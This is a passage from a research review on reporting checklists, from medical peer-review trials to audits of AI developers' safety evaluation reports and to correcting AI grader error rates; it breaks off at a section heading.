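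Journals could instead leave the checking to peer reviewers, who already read the paper closely. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested two changes at once on 115 papers at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. For some papers, the reviewers received a letter suggesting that they use CONSORT, STARD or a similar checklist, and some papers had a statistician as an additional reviewer. Two people who did not know which group each paper was in scored it before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180.

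Suggesting a checklist to reviewers raised the score by 0.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 2.1), which could be chance. Adding a statistician raised it by 5.5 points (4.3 to 6.7). The journal did not ask reviewers whether they had used the checklist, so some may not have read it.

A more specific reminder did not help either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials in which reviewers received an email that briefly described ten important items authors often omit and told reviewers to ask for any that were missing. One trial used CONSORT and covered 243 published papers from seven journals. The other used SPIRIT, a checklist for the protocols of planned trials, and covered 178 papers from *BMJ Open*.

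Papers whose reviewers received the reminder adequately reported 69.3% of the CONSORT items, compared with 66.6% for the other papers, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 8.0). For SPIRIT, papers reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers are already overworked and may know the checklists no better than authors do. The reviewers may also have asked for the missing items, and the authors may not have supplied them.

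Results were better when a journal gave the job to a specialist. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues describe a 2011 trial, again at *Medicina Clínica*, of 92 papers that had already passed the usual review. For 51 of them, a senior statistician compared the paper with the relevant checklist, usually STROBE, which covers observational studies, and wrote an additional review for the authors. These reviews averaged 13 or 14 requests and took about 70 minutes each to prepare.

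On a five-point scale of overall quality, papers with the additional review improved by 0.25 points more than the others (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), so the main result was not statistically significant. Four papers in the comparison group had received the additional review by mistake. When the researchers moved them to the additional-review group, the difference grew to 0.33 and became significant. The proportion of papers that improved was also higher with the additional review, at 43% compared with 20% for the others. However, the people scoring the papers guessed the group correctly 62% of the time, and this may have influenced their scores.

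Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, found a clearer effect in a much smaller trial of 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. All the manuscripts came with a completed CONSORT checklist, as the journal requires, but on average they adequately reported only 4.6 of the eight essential items the researchers had selected.

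For half of the papers, a doctoral student who had spent two years studying reporting guidelines checked these items and wrote a list of specific requests, with examples of good wording. The journal's editor included the list in the decision letter with the ordinary reviews. After revision, the checked papers reported an average of 7.0 items and the others 5.7. The difference was 1.43 items after adjusting for the papers' starting scores (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Authors revised nine of the checked papers, and six of those nine reported all eight items.

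The journal rejected the other three checked papers and three in the comparison group, so the researchers had to estimate their final scores. The effect disappears under the most pessimistic assumptions, although Blanco and colleagues consider those very unlikely. The trial also involved only one journal and one checker.

### Who checks, and when

| Trial | Who compares the paper with the checklist | When | Result |
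|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | The authors | Submission | 1 of 38 subitems improved |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | The usual reviewers, if they choose to | Peer review | No significant effect from suggesting a checklist |
| Speich and colleagues | The usual reviewers, after an email | Peer review | Increases of 2.7 and 0.5 percentage points, neither significant |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | A senior statistician | After the usual review, before revision | 43% of papers improved, against 20%; main result not significant |
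| Blanco and colleagues | A researcher who specializes in checklists | Alongside peer review | 1.43 more items out of 8 |

The expert check by Blanco and colleagues raised reporting by about 18 percentage points, compared with 2 or 3 at most for the requests and reminders. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the trials used different items and the confidence interval for the expert check runs from about 4 to 32 points. Speich and colleagues still recommend that journals hire expert reviewers, and write that two trials have shown a strong improvement from doing so. This overstates the result of the 2011 trial, which Cobo and colleagues themselves called smaller than expected and "not definitively demonstrated".

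Pooling different kinds of checking can hide this pattern. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* concluded that having reviewers use a checklist had no effect on the final manuscript. It combined two trials at *Medicina Clínica* that totaled 152 papers, which matches the 92 papers from 2011 plus the 60 from 2007 that were reviewed without a statistician. The average therefore appears to mix a letter that reviewers could ignore with a detailed check by an expert.

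The person who checks a manuscript against the checklist may not need to be senior. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that early-career researchers with some training and an online CONSORT tool detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process. The study did not test whether the published papers improved.

Timing also seems to matter. Blanco and colleagues cite two earlier trials of online tools based on CONSORT. A tool that helped authors while they were writing led to a moderate improvement, but one they received when revising did not.

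The best evidence that authors can do the checking themselves comes from Nature and its sister journals. From May 2013, they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist when revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 443 articles from before and after the change with 436 articles on similar topics in other journals. The main measure was how many papers on live animals covered random assignment to groups, blinding, sample size calculation, and the exclusion of animals from the analysis.

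Before the change, none of 203 papers in the Nature journals covered all four. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16%) did. In the other journals, only one paper did in each period, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the increase. Another study of the same policy, *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, shows why such a comparison is useful. It found that papers in *Nature* and *Cell* taken together became more likely to report the animals' sex, but the change was not significant in either journal alone, so the checklist was probably not the only cause.

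Reporting rose at the Nature journals but not in the trial at PLOS ONE, where about 1% of papers covered the same four points with or without a checklist. One possible reason is that authors revising a paper for a Nature journal are close to a valuable publication and will do whatever the editors ask. Nature also used a shorter form, with 10 items, and asked authors directly whether they had taken each measure. Nature did not assign the policy at random, so other changes at its journals in 2013 may also have contributed. Even after the rise, five in six papers at the Nature journals left out at least one of the four points.

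### Disclosure, conduct and reproducibility

A checklist could lead authors to disclose more about what they did, help researchers do the work better, and make it easier for other people to repeat the study and get the same result. The trials above measured only disclosure or the overall quality of the written paper. Cobo and colleagues note that their scale "assess[es] the quality of the research report" and does not rate the research.

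The Nature study makes it unusually easy to separate what authors disclosed from what they did, because they could satisfy an item by stating that they had not taken the measure. After the policy change, 63% of the animal studies addressed blinding, with 42 papers reporting that they had used it and 73 that they had not. For sample size, 27 papers reported a calculation and 90 stated that there was none. Most of the gain therefore came from authors admitting weaknesses they would previously have left out.

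Those admissions are useful because readers can discount an unblinded study only if they know it was unblinded. But admitting a lack of blinding does not improve the experiment. The share of papers reporting blinding rose from 4% to 23%, which could mean that more researchers used it or that more of those who used it reported it. The second explanation seems more likely for papers submitted soon after the change, because most of the experiments were finished by the time researchers saw the checklist.

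As the STARD studies suggested, a late check cannot fix much of what a checklist covers. In the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, the statistician made a request about sample size for 92% of the papers. Cobo and colleagues also found that authors followed the usual reviewers' suggestions more closely than those based on checklists. Like Korevaar, they want researchers to know the requirements from the start of a study.

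By contrast, the before-and-after study of TRIPOD found that adherence barely changed but several methods improved. For this study, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues recorded both what researchers had done and how completely they described it.

| What researchers did | 2012 to 2014 | 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted predicted risks against actual outcomes | 50% | 82% |
| Replaced missing values with several plausible estimates | 38% | 50% |
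| Checked for overfitting through internal validation | 62% | 74% |
| Chose predictors by testing each one separately (discouraged) | 67% | 44% |
| Kept or dropped predictors through a stepwise procedure (discouraged) | 63% | 48% |

All five moved in the recommended direction, but only the change in the first row is clearly larger than chance would produce, because the samples were small (32 papers in the first period and 38 in the second). Methods can improve while adherence stays flat because TRIPOD also covers titles, abstracts and descriptions of patients, which have little to do with how well researchers built the model. The study cannot show that TRIPOD caused the improvement, and the researchers could count only the methods that authors mentioned.

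What researchers disclose and how they conduct their research can therefore change independently, so an improvement in one is poor evidence of an improvement in the other. The AI equivalent of the Nature result would be a model report in which the developer discloses that nobody had measured the grader's error rate.

Evidence on reproducibility is scarcer still. None of these trials included repeats of the studies to test whether fuller papers led to more successful replications. Cobo and colleagues call the quality of a paper a "surrogate" for the real aims of research, including reproducibility. As some indirect support, the Nature study cites earlier findings that animal experiments tend to give inflated estimates of biological effects when their papers do not report measures against bias. Such results would be harder to replicate. But this is a correlation, and careful researchers may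 both run better experiments and describe them more fully.

Disclosure is still necessary for independent repetition, because nobody can repeat a study whose essential steps are missing from the paper. However, disclosure does not guarantee that a repetition will produce the same result.

### Checklists at machine learning conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, some of which have used reproducibility checklists for years. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, ran a reproducibility program in 2019. Natural language processing (NLP) conferences adopted a checklist that Dodge and colleagues introduced that year, and *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) describes how it worked.

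Each item named a piece of information, such as the number of parameters in each model. Authors marked "yes" if their paper included it, "no" if it did not, or "not applicable". They had to complete the form to submit a paper, but the paper did not have to include any of the information. Reviewers could see the answers, and the conferences asked them to assess how reproducible the work was. The completed forms did not appear with the published papers.

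This design resembles the policy that failed at PLOS ONE, because authors had to fill in the form but didn't have to disclose the information it covered. Unlike that policy, it gave reviewers the answers while they were judging reproducibility and let them see from an honest "no" what was missing. However, reminders to reviewers had little effect in the medical trials, and readers of the published paper never saw the form.

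The answers are also self-reported, so counting them does not measure adherence. In the *BMJ Open* trial, every author had submitted a completed checklist, yet the papers adequately reported little more than half of the items checked. A study that counted "yes" answers at NLP conferences could similarly overstate disclosure unless someone compared a sample of the answers with the papers.

### Can AI models check adherence?

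Expert checking works best, but it is slow. Blanco and colleagues took an average of 87 minutes per paper to check eight items, and a full checklist would take longer. An AI model that could do the same job would save most of that time, especially for model reports that run to hundreds of pages.

Early results were mixed. Laï-king and Paroubek (2024), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, turned the items in CONSORT's shorter checklist for abstracts into yes-or-no questions about 139 abstracts that experts had already assessed. The best combination of model and prompt answered 85% of the questions correctly. Always answering "no" would have scored 70% on the larger of the two sets of abstracts.

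Full papers proved harder to check. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models the text of 150 published trials and compared their answers with expert judgments on 37 subitems. Agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.28 at best. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best models overall, was right on 81% of the judgments, but a program that rated every item as adequately reported would have scored 70%, the share the experts rated that way.

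The models were worst at finding omissions, which is the main purpose of such a check. He and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged omissions that are real with the share of real omissions that a model flags. The best score was 0.385, compared with almost 0.89 for recognizing items that authors had reported. Models often marked an item as not applicable because the paper did not mention it, when they should have flagged it as omitted. They also mistook descriptions of how researchers generated a random sequence for descriptions of how researchers concealed it.

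The instructions may have been part of the problem. The prompt asked models to list only the items that were missing or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as adequately reported. Requiring a verdict and a supporting quotation for every item would prevent this, and a person could check the quotations quickly. The models were also given no examples and did not see the papers' figures or tables.

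The models in that study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current models can do. However new the model, an adherence checker is itself a test, with omissions as its target condition. Anyone who relies on it needs to know its sensitivity and specificity on reports that experts have already scored, rather than its overall accuracy.

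A reliable checker would also need someone to act on its findings. In the *BMJ Open* trial, authors received the requests in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish their paper. Even an accurate list of omissions would have much less effect if authors could ignore it.

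## What do AI evaluation reports disclose when measured against the checklists proposed for them?

In 2025, researchers checked three leading developers' model reports against a checklist. For individual tests, the reports generally satisfied about half of the applicable items or fewer, even with credit for partial answers. Audits of academic papers and public benchmark results found larger gaps, often in basic facts such as the test date or the model's settings.

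The evidence here comes from audits against four checklists that researchers proposed, not against the guidance or standards issued by OpenAI, governments and evaluators' associations. STREAM is for developers' model reports, and VERSIO-AI is for academic papers. Evaluation Cards describe individual results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method. The fourth checklist covers the design of safety benchmarks. Because the checklists apply to different documents, the percentages from their audits are not comparable. All four appeared in August 2025 or later, so most of the people whose work was audited could not have used them.

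### STREAM and three model reports from 2025

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|
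| Threat relevance | The danger that the test relates to, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, who or what did the grading, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques for drawing out performance |
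| Model performance | Typical or best scores, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | Human scores and how the evaluators recruited and tested those people, or the reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions about future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

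Like STARD, STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the test itself. Its scoring rubric defines what earns partial and full credit for each criterion. Sharing a rubric should make different teams' scores easier to compare than they were for STARD, and partial credit avoids TRIPOD's all-or-nothing scoring.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their judgments to the companies and considered objections before finalizing the scores. All three had helped write STREAM, and their paper gives no kappa or similar measure of how often they initially agreed.

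The 28 criteria count as 23 because some are alternatives. For example, a developer describes either human graders or an automated one. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those 16 were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it overstates how much each one discloses. Scores for individual tests were much lower.

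| Model report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, on laboratory research (the report's highest score) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test and a test of weapons-related knowledge (tied for the report's highest score) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

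Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about these tests for a useful comparison. The results therefore describe some of the best reporting available in spring 2025.

The developers often left out different information. For example, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

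Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than those models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology scores are not directly comparable, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test than the model had.

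No report met seven of the criteria, including those that call for a sample question, a full description of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Without a sample question, readers could not tell whether the test required a model to recall facts or to plan and reason, which have very different implications for risk.

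Developers may have left such details out for security or commercial reasons, or to keep test questions out of training data. Reed and colleagues think developers may also have omitted some items because nobody had considered them important. They recommend publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, which would reveal little about the rest of the test.

### One virology test, two versions

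The virology test also shows that an accurate score can mislead readers who do not know how the evaluators set up the test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single correct answer from a list. In the version SecureBio later recommended, the model must identify every correct answer and gets no credit for an incomplete set.

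| Model | One correct answer (OpenAI) | All correct answers (SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (older) | 59% | 35% |
| o3 (newer) | 59% | 44% |

On the harder version, o3 scored 9 percentage points higher than its predecessor, a relative improvement of about a quarter. A reader who saw only OpenAI's result would conclude that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

The harder version leaves less room for lucky guesses and partial knowledge. On a question with five options, a blind guess has a 20% chance of being right if only one option is correct, but about a 3% chance if any combination could be correct. A model that can spot one right answer without understanding the whole problem will do much better on the easier version. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier version could usefully measure.

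This explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and the two organizations ran their tests separately, so the answer format was not the only difference. OpenAI did disclose that it had used the single-answer format. It could hardly have compared that format with SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published the method only after the o3 report came out. STREAM now includes a criterion for reporting any departure from a benchmark's standard method. OpenAI had already reported such a departure well for ProtocolQA, which it changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

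Changing the format can hide progress in a dangerous skill, which matters most to a developer who wants to use the result to rule that skill out.

### VERSIO-AI and academic papers

Academic researchers also test AI models, usually for performance on practical tasks rather than for safety. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of publications for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and used an AI model to select and analyze the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task. Their VERSIO-AI checklist accompanies this audit.

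The 13 items cover the exact model version, how and when the researchers used it, what they compared it with, and settings such as reasoning, tools and prompts. They also cover the number of runs and whether the conclusions fit the evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor recommend that journals reject papers that fail any of three items: the exact version, the class of models the claims concern, and whether the model was in reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before it answers. They estimate that these three would add about two sentences to a typical methods section.

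VERSIO-AI is still a draft by two researchers, who invited comments for 60 days, whereas STARD and TRIPOD went through much broader consultation before publication. The article and the checklist's separate specification differ on which omissions should lead to rejection; the specification lists the model version and the evaluation date.

The full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, and medicine and education were overrepresented in that quarter. These papers disclosed some checklist items far more often than others.

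| Detail | Share of full texts that disclosed it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.2% |

Abstracts disclosed less, and only 2.2% of those about models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. The share of full texts that disclosed all applicable settings rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but Gringras and Salahshoor found no upward trend in the share that gave the evaluation date.

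The last row of the table is a strict measure, because a paper that omits one setting counts the same as one that omits them all. The low figure for dates partly reflects which journals the audit covered. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that 50.9% of the papers gave the date and 96.9% gave the model version. But only 15.1% adequately addressed the randomness in the model's answers, and 6.3% addressed web access.

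Omitting the date may seem like a small matter, but it limited what the audit itself could establish. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to know how far the models in published papers lagged behind the best model available at the time of the test. They measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. For each paper:

gap = (index score of the best model available on the evaluation date) − (index score of the best model the paper tested)

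When a paper gave no test date, they assumed that the test had taken place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming 365 days reduced the median to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. The literature lagged under every assumption, but the size of the lag depended heavily on the test date, which most authors had left out. Among the 746 papers that did give a date, the median gap was 3.52 points, although authors who record the date may also choose newer models.

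The audit also illustrates how much settings could affect a score. Gringras and Salahshoor start from a published score of 80.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, apply nine downgrades in turn, such as removing tools and reasoning, and arrive at 9.9%. This is weak evidence of the true effect, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements on that benchmark, and each of those also involved switching to an older model.

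These findings do not transfer directly to developers' safety reports, because developers know exactly which model they tested and usually test it when it is new. The more important limit of VERSIO-AI for safety evaluations is that none of its 13 items concerns the grader. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) proposes a similar list of facts about the model, but includes the model used as a judge. It also warns that a consumer name such as "ChatGPT" does not describe the model reproducibly, since the company can change the model behind that name.

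### Evaluation Cards and public benchmark results

STREAM and VERSIO-AI depend on someone filling in a form or reading a report closely. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, argue that forms of this kind have rarely caught on because they duplicate work that developers already do for their model reports. Their system instead collects existing results from public databases and leaderboards, converts them to a common format, and displays what is missing. (*Evaluation Cards* are separate from *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal based on a review of common problems in evaluation reporting.)

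To decide what the cards should contain, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that recommend evaluation or reporting practices and extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The resulting framework covers every stage of an evaluation, from its purpose and design to later maintenance. The online system includes only part of the framework, because public documents rarely record details such as pilot runs.

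The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting from a short list needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks, the list contains only the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, and the maximum answer length. Each was missing in more than 93% of cases. For tests of agents, no result included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work.

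Independent evaluators disclosed more than developers did. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which the database had results from both, developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while independent evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

Reuel and colleagues also scored how completely each benchmark itself was documented. The median benchmark had three of 28 fields filled in (10.7%). This figure probably reflects gaps in the database more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' creators. The database takes its descriptions from an automated tool, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. The median benchmark was therefore probably one the tool had not described, even if its creators had written a thorough paper.

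The same caution applies to the missing settings. Evaluation Cards measure what a reader can find in structured public records, so they may miss a temperature that a developer reported in a PDF nobody had converted into the database. A STARD-style adherence study would need to check a sample of the original documents.

Missing settings matter most when two organizations get different results, because a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the temperature, the prompt, chance or an error. Only 1.8% of model and benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers could rarely check one source against another. Of the 181 groups in which different organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) contained scores that differed by more than the system's 5% threshold, but across all pairs with results from more than one party, the share with such differences was only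 7.2%.

### A checklist for safety benchmarks

Most of the results in that database concern general abilities rather than safety. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and drew on risk management and measurement theory to write a 37-item checklist. One person classified the benchmarks and another reviewed the classifications, and Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as indicative.

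| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Tests only risks that its creators had defined in advance | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass or fail results | 79% |
| Tests only a single exchange with the model | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an outside standard | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of harm | 17% |

Most of these rows describe the benchmarks' design. The row on excluded risks is the clearest measure of disclosure, and about two-thirds of the benchmarks fell short on it. A developer who cites a high score on one of those benchmarks may suggest that the model is generally safe, when the test covered only a few known dangers.

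As an example, Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The benchmark fully met 7 of the 37 items, partly met 15 and did not meet 15. Its creators measured agreement between the automated grader and people, with a kappa of 0.86, but reported refusal rates without confidence intervals.

That score isn't comparable to STARD adherence scores because many of the 37 items concern what the creators should do, such as testing several agents together, looking for leaked test questions, and involving the communities that a harm affects, rather than what they should report. AIR 2024 got no credit for the item on multiple agents or interactive tests because it includes no such tests. The creators could have met the corresponding item in a reporting guideline by stating that they tested only single exchanges. Including both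 kinds of item makes the checklist more useful to someone designing a benchmark, but a low score could mean poor disclosure, a limited test or both.

Yu and colleagues also recommend adjusting results for how common each kind of request is in real use:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Their worked example inadvertently shows why authors should publish the numbers behind a result. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests about violence and extremism, which made up 0.79% of real conversations in the dataset they used. Multiplying the share not refused by the prevalence, 0.194 × 0.0079, gives about 0.0015, but their table lists 0.0115, more than seven times as much. For sexual content, the formula gives 0.009 and the table lists 0.0012. Readers can detect these errors only because the refusal rates and prevalences appear alongside the results. STARD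 includes the two-by-two table for the same reason.

### Are developers disclosing more over time?

STREAM still seems to be at version 1, and no one appears to have audited 2026 model reports against it. The best structured evidence on developers' safety reports is therefore more than a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed but did not measure this.

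A comparison from late 2025 gives their impression some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits an Anthropic system card with describing the test environment, the elicitation setup, human and AI comparisons, and thresholds for ruling capabilities in or out, and notes that the final tests used the released version of the model. This is a coarser measure than STREAM's, because a report can describe its elicitation and still omit details readers need to judge whether stronger elicitation could have changed the result.

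By a broader measure, however, transparency appears to have fallen. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in the previous edition, according to the AI Index report that Gringras and Salahshoor cite. They take the fall as a sign that reporting has not kept up with increasingly complex models.

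The drop of about 17 points may overstate the change in companies' behavior, because the index's team designed new indicators for 2025. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller decline of 9 points for a weighted average of major developers. The index's 2025 average also hides large differences between companies. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the other 12 companies averaged about 36.

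The index covers many subjects besides testing, so a falling score does not show that developers disclose less about their safety evaluations. But according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the index also found that no major developer adequately disclosed how much its test data overlapped with its training data. A model trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

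Vishwarupe and colleagues argue more generally that disclosure is worst where the consequences are greatest. They say researchers usually publish the questions for ordinary capability benchmarks but release little more than summary figures for safety evaluations. They add that when outside teams try to draw out dangerous behavior, developers almost never publish the procedure or explain the threshold. This fits the STREAM audit, but the claim rests on their own assessment of typical practice, not on a count of reports. Developers also have better reasons to withhold a test about weapons than one about mathematics.

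Their 2026 example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute, published evaluations. This was much more than most developers provide, but important parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and many of the capability tests relied on Anthropic's internal methods, so outsiders could not repeat them.

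### How the AI checklists compare with STARD

Together, the four AI checklists cover much of STARD and add items with no medical equivalent, such as those on reasoning and elicitation. VERSIO-AI has the most detail on the model's settings but nothing on grading or thresholds. STREAM covers those two best but has little on how evaluators chose the questions.

Three STARD topics have no clear counterpart in any of the four AI checklists: what the people reading each test already knew, how researchers handled missing and unclear results, and the two-by-two table. Medical authors often omit the last two even when a journal requires them. An evaluator could discard every run in which the model crashed or gave an ambiguous answer without saying so, and still satisfy most of the AI checklists' items on results.

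In the table, "none" means that no item is clearly devoted to the topic. The Evaluation Cards column is less certain than the others because it is based on the framework's broad headings and the online system's main fields.

| STARD topic | STREAM | VERSIO-AI | Evaluation Cards | Safety benchmark checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | Threat and relevant capabilities | Class of models that the claims concern | Goals and context | Risks covered and left out |
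| How researchers found and chose the cases | Number of questions and one example | None | How the creators developed the questions | Source of the prompts and how well they represent real use |
| Index test in enough detail to repeat it | Model version, safeguards, elicitation and grading | Version, date, reasoning, tools, prompts and sampling | Settings for each run | Access date, settings, random seeds, grader version and rubric |
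| Reference standard | Whether anyone compared the automated grader with people or other graders | None | Validation of the scoring | Agreement between raters |
| Threshold, and whether it was prespecified | Results that rule a capability in or out, and whether the developer registered the conditions for changing its conclusion | None | Preregistration in general | None |
| What the people reading each test already knew | None | None | None | None |
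| Missing and unclear results | None | None | None | None |
| Sample size and the reason for it | Number of questions and runs, without a reason | Number of runs per question | None | None |
| Two-by-two table | None | None | None | None |
| Confidence intervals | A measure of uncertainty | None | None | Confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds |
| Limitations | Notable disagreements about the results | Whether the conclusion fits the evidence | Known limitations | Limits on applying the results elsewhere |
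| Registration | Only for the conditions that would change the conclusion | None | Link to a preregistration | None |
| Funding | None | None | Whether the developer or an outside party reported the result | None |

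## What should a report say about the grader?

Developers should report who or what graded the outputs, how often that grader made each kind of mistake, and how they measured those error rates. When harmful outputs are rare, a grader that is right 98% of the time can make the rate of harm appear almost three times as high as it is.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing with a given input. A program can sometimes determine this, for example by checking whether the model deleted a file it should have left alone. More often this takes judgment, and evaluators commonly use another AI model because people are slow and expensive.

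### Why the observed rate is biased

Suppose that a positive result means a harmful output. The grader flags the harmful outputs that it catches, plus the harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, then 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless outputs. The observed harm rate is therefore 2.88% (288 of 10,000), and more than two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless.

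Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point, and too low above it:

crossover point = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

This grader overstates the rate of harmful outputs when the true rate is below 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. So even a fairly good grader will overstate how common a rare problem is. A grader that misses most harmful outputs but raises almost no false alarms will usually understate the rate.

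### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI graders.

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088/0.88, which recovers the true rate of 1%. But evaluators have to estimate the grader's two error rates, and a small mistake in the false-positive rate can change the result a lot. The table shows the corrected rate under different assumptions, with the observed rate fixed at 2.88%.

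| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 98% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 97% | −0.1% |
| 80% | 98% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 0.9% |

A ten-percentage-point error in sensitivity barely changes the answer, but a one-point error in specificity can double it or make it negative. The answer is negative at 97% specificity because such a grader should wrongly flag about 3% of harmless outputs, which is more than this grader flagged in total.

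Evaluators measure a grader's specificity on outputs that human labelers have judged harmless, and they need many such outputs to tell 97% from 98%. Among 200 harmless outputs, a grader with 98% specificity wrongly flags four on average and one with 97% wrongly flags six, a difference that could easily be chance. A 95% confidence interval of one point either side of 98% requires about 750 harmless outputs (1.96² × 0.98 × 0.02 / 0.01²). Even with that many, the interval would exclude 97% only about half the time. To exclude it 80% of the time, evaluators need roughly 2,000.

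### The confidence interval

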